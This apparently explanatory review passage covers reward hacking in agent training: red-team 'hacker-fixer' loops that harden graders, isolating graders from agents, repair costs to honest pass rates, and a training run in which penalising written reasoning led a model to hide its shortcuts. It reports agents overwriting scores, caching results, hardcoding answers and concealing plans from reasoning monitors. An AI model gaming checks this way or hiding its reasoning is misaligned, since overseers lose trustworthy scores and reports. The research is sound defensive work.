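Gabor and colleagues' results are better evidence of the judges' false alarms than of their misses. People reviewed the solutions that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a shortcut that every method missed would usually count as honest. No agent had trained against these judges either, and the Gaia2 experiment suggests that a judge could become much less accurate if it also supplied the reward.

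### Using models to attack and repair graders

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training begins. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks, drawn from five sets, without solving them. The models could not read the graders. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Many of these tasks had several weaknesses. In one that required setting up a virtual display, agents found three ways to fake it.

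The 16% figure is uncertain. A follow-up by an overlapping team reports 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, for an audit with the same three models and the same number of successful exploits (3,632), so the difference seems to come from how the teams counted tasks. Both figures measure how many tasks a model can exploit when told to, not how often it would do so unprompted.

Zhong and colleagues then used language models to repair the graders in a repeating cycle:

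1. A "hacker" reads the grader and tries to pass the task without solving it.
2. If it succeeds, a "fixer" changes the grader to block that exploit.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver can still pass.
4. The hacker attacks the new grader, for up to ten rounds.

Fixers working on different tasks could share their repairs. The researchers wanted to find out whether today's models can prepare graders for more capable ones, so they ran the cycle with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the resulting graders against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that could not read them.

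The cycle worked best on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. It cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks from 76% to 0%, and of Claude Opus 4.7's from 61% to 0%. It also cut Gemini's success rate from 62% to 0% when the researchers told the model about exploits that other people had published. They tested only one task, but all the KernelBench tasks in the study share the same grader, which made the problem easier because a repair for any task could protect the others.

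The KernelBench test is less demanding than it may appear because the researchers collected the attacks once and scored the same programs with every version of the grader. The attackers, unlike an agent in training, could not adapt to the repairs. Zero successes in 49 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, which would be enough for an agent to find the exploit during reinforcement learning and repeat it.

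On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell only from 39% to 17%. With hints about known exploits, it fell from 50% to 39%. Each task has its own tests, so fixing one task's tests is less likely to help with others. Some weaknesses can't be fixed by changing the tests. One task required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the grader could not distinguish this from ordinary deletion because both left the same visible result.

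### Separating the agent from its grader

Many exploits work because the agent and the grader share a computer. An agent that can change the grader's files, or the programs the grader relies on, can pass without solving the task. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues therefore moved the grader to a separate environment before they began the cycle of attack and repair in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026). Only specified output files pass from the agent's environment to the grader's.

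They also checked each repair more thoroughly. A reviewer rejected changes that weakened the tests or altered the task, the new grader had to accept a stored set of honest solutions, and a solver then had to complete the task from scratch. For Terminal Bench, the cycle used a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the results when Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, attempted 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

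| Version of the grader | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without help | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks by a model that could read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate environment and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| As above, without checks on the repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

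Moving the grader stopped most of the known exploits, which often relied on tampering with it. It hardly affected an attacker that could read the grader, because that attacker could design output files to suit the tests. The repairs lowered the success rate of those attacks from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only to 63.1% after 15 rounds.

The follow-up also qualifies the earlier success on KernelBench. The success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks there fell from 93.1% to 0%, but when the model could read the repaired grader, it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts. An agent in training normally cannot read the grader, but it learns which of a very large number of attempts passed and can discover weaknesses that way. The risk in training probably lies between 0% and 81.1%. Zeng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with repaired graders to future work, so no result yet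 shows how long these repairs would last against an agent that trains on them.

Other developers separate the agent from the grader from the start. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 steps in which the agent extends its own earlier code. After each step, the grader copies the agent's work into a separate container and rebuilds the program from its source. The program runs without permission to change its score or read the expected answers. The agent can practise on some public checks, but most of the grading uses hidden ones.

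The team attacked early versions of its own graders, and several failed. One attack overwrote the recorded score. Another stored earlier results, which made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs each time it measures speed.

Running the agent and the grader in separate containers protects the score and the test files, but the grader still has to evaluate the agent's output. Separation would not have blocked the meaningless answers in Gaia2, because the weakness was in the judge.

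### What repairs cost in honest solutions

A grader can block every attack by rejecting all submissions, so a fall in successful attacks is hard to interpret without the pass rate for honest work. The table compares attack success and honest pass rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model used in all the tests. The attack figures are for attempts without hints or access to the grader. The two studies used different tasks and slightly different definitions of a successful attack.

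| Tasks | Study | Successful attacks, before and after | Honest attempts that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, before the repairs were relaxed | Zhong and colleagues | 76% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| KernelBench, after the repairs were relaxed | Zhong and colleagues | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| Terminal Bench | Zhong and colleagues | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |
| KernelBench | Zeng and colleagues | 51% → 2% | 93% → 91% |
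| Terminal Bench | Zeng and colleagues | 23% → 8% | 81% → 79% |
| SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks | Zeng and colleagues | 71% → 28% | 93% → 85% |

The complete failure in the first row came from a shortcut in the research. To save time, Zhong and colleagues checked each KernelBench repair with a single reference solution instead of using a language model as the solver. That solution never used the standard submission method recommended in the task instructions, so it still passed when the fixers blocked that method along with the exploits. The researchers then had a model relax the excessive restrictions, which restored the pass rate for honest solutions without making the attacks work again.

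On Terminal Bench, where a language model acted as solver, the damage was smaller but harder to undo. In one task, an agent had to correct a faulty statistical program. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference version. The test blocked agents that faked the result, but it also rejected solutions that used a legitimate variation of the method.

The checks in the follow-up prevented much of this harm. Repairs reduced Opus 5's honest pass rate on Terminal Bench by about 22 points without any checks, compared with two points with them. In one case, a repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task, but a new honest solution failed because it needed a file that the repair had blocked. The fixer restored the file and kept the added tests.

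The simplified model of training gives a way to weigh these costs. On Terminal Bench, Zhong and colleagues' repairs lowered e from 0.39 to 0.17 and h from 0.76 to 0.65, so e/h fell from about 0.5 to 0.26. The repairs made cheating less attractive even though they rejected more honest work. A repair that halved both e and h would leave the ratio unchanged and slow learning.

But honest work already passed more often than cheating before the repairs, partly because the researchers had removed the tasks that their solver could not complete, which left 77 of the original 100 Terminal Bench tasks. The follow-up also excluded tasks that its solver could not complete. The excluded tasks may be the most dangerous ones in training. If an agent solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and an exploit works in 17%, the exploit succeeds more than eight times as often as honest work (e/h > 8).

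Gabor and colleagues' results suggest that agents cheat more when a grader rejects honest work. In nine of their problems, the tests contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several correct answers. The three agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. The researchers identified two of the nine problems while reviewing the agents' work, which may exaggerate the difference somewhat, but the difference is probably too large for that alone to explain.

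### A penalty on written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search this text for plans to take a shortcut. This check does not depend on the tests, but it remains useful only as long as the model has no incentive to leave its plans out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%. That figure overstates the improvement, because the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

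If a model takes N shortcuts and mentions a share s of them, someone who reads its reasoning will find about s·N. Without the penalty, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts it took. With the penalty, it took about 54 for every 100 it would otherwise have taken, and mentioned 63.6% of them, or about 35. The measured count therefore fell by about 61%, while the true number fell by about 46%. The rest of the apparent improvement came from the model mentioning a smaller share of the shortcuts it took. The count would have fallen just as far if the model had still taken 100 shortcuts and mentioned only 35. A model can therefore reduce such a penalty as much by not mentioning shortcuts as by not taking them, and training will tend to favour whichever is easier.

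Before such training, a fall in the count is reasonable evidence that the model is taking fewer shortcuts, because nothing is pushing s down. Once the count affects the reward, training may also push s down. The same applies to a test suite or judge whose passes are rewarded, except that the agent gains by finding cases that the grader wrongly passes. A held-out check for shortcuts the model does not mention could examine its code and actions.

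Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow this policy can still repair a grader when the reasoning reveals a weakness in it, so that the shortcut no longer earns a pass. They have to be more careful about using the reasoning to choose between models. A team that trained many versions and kept the one whose reasoning mentioned the fewest shortcuts could end up with the version that was best at leaving them out of its reasoning, even if no training run had included a penalty.
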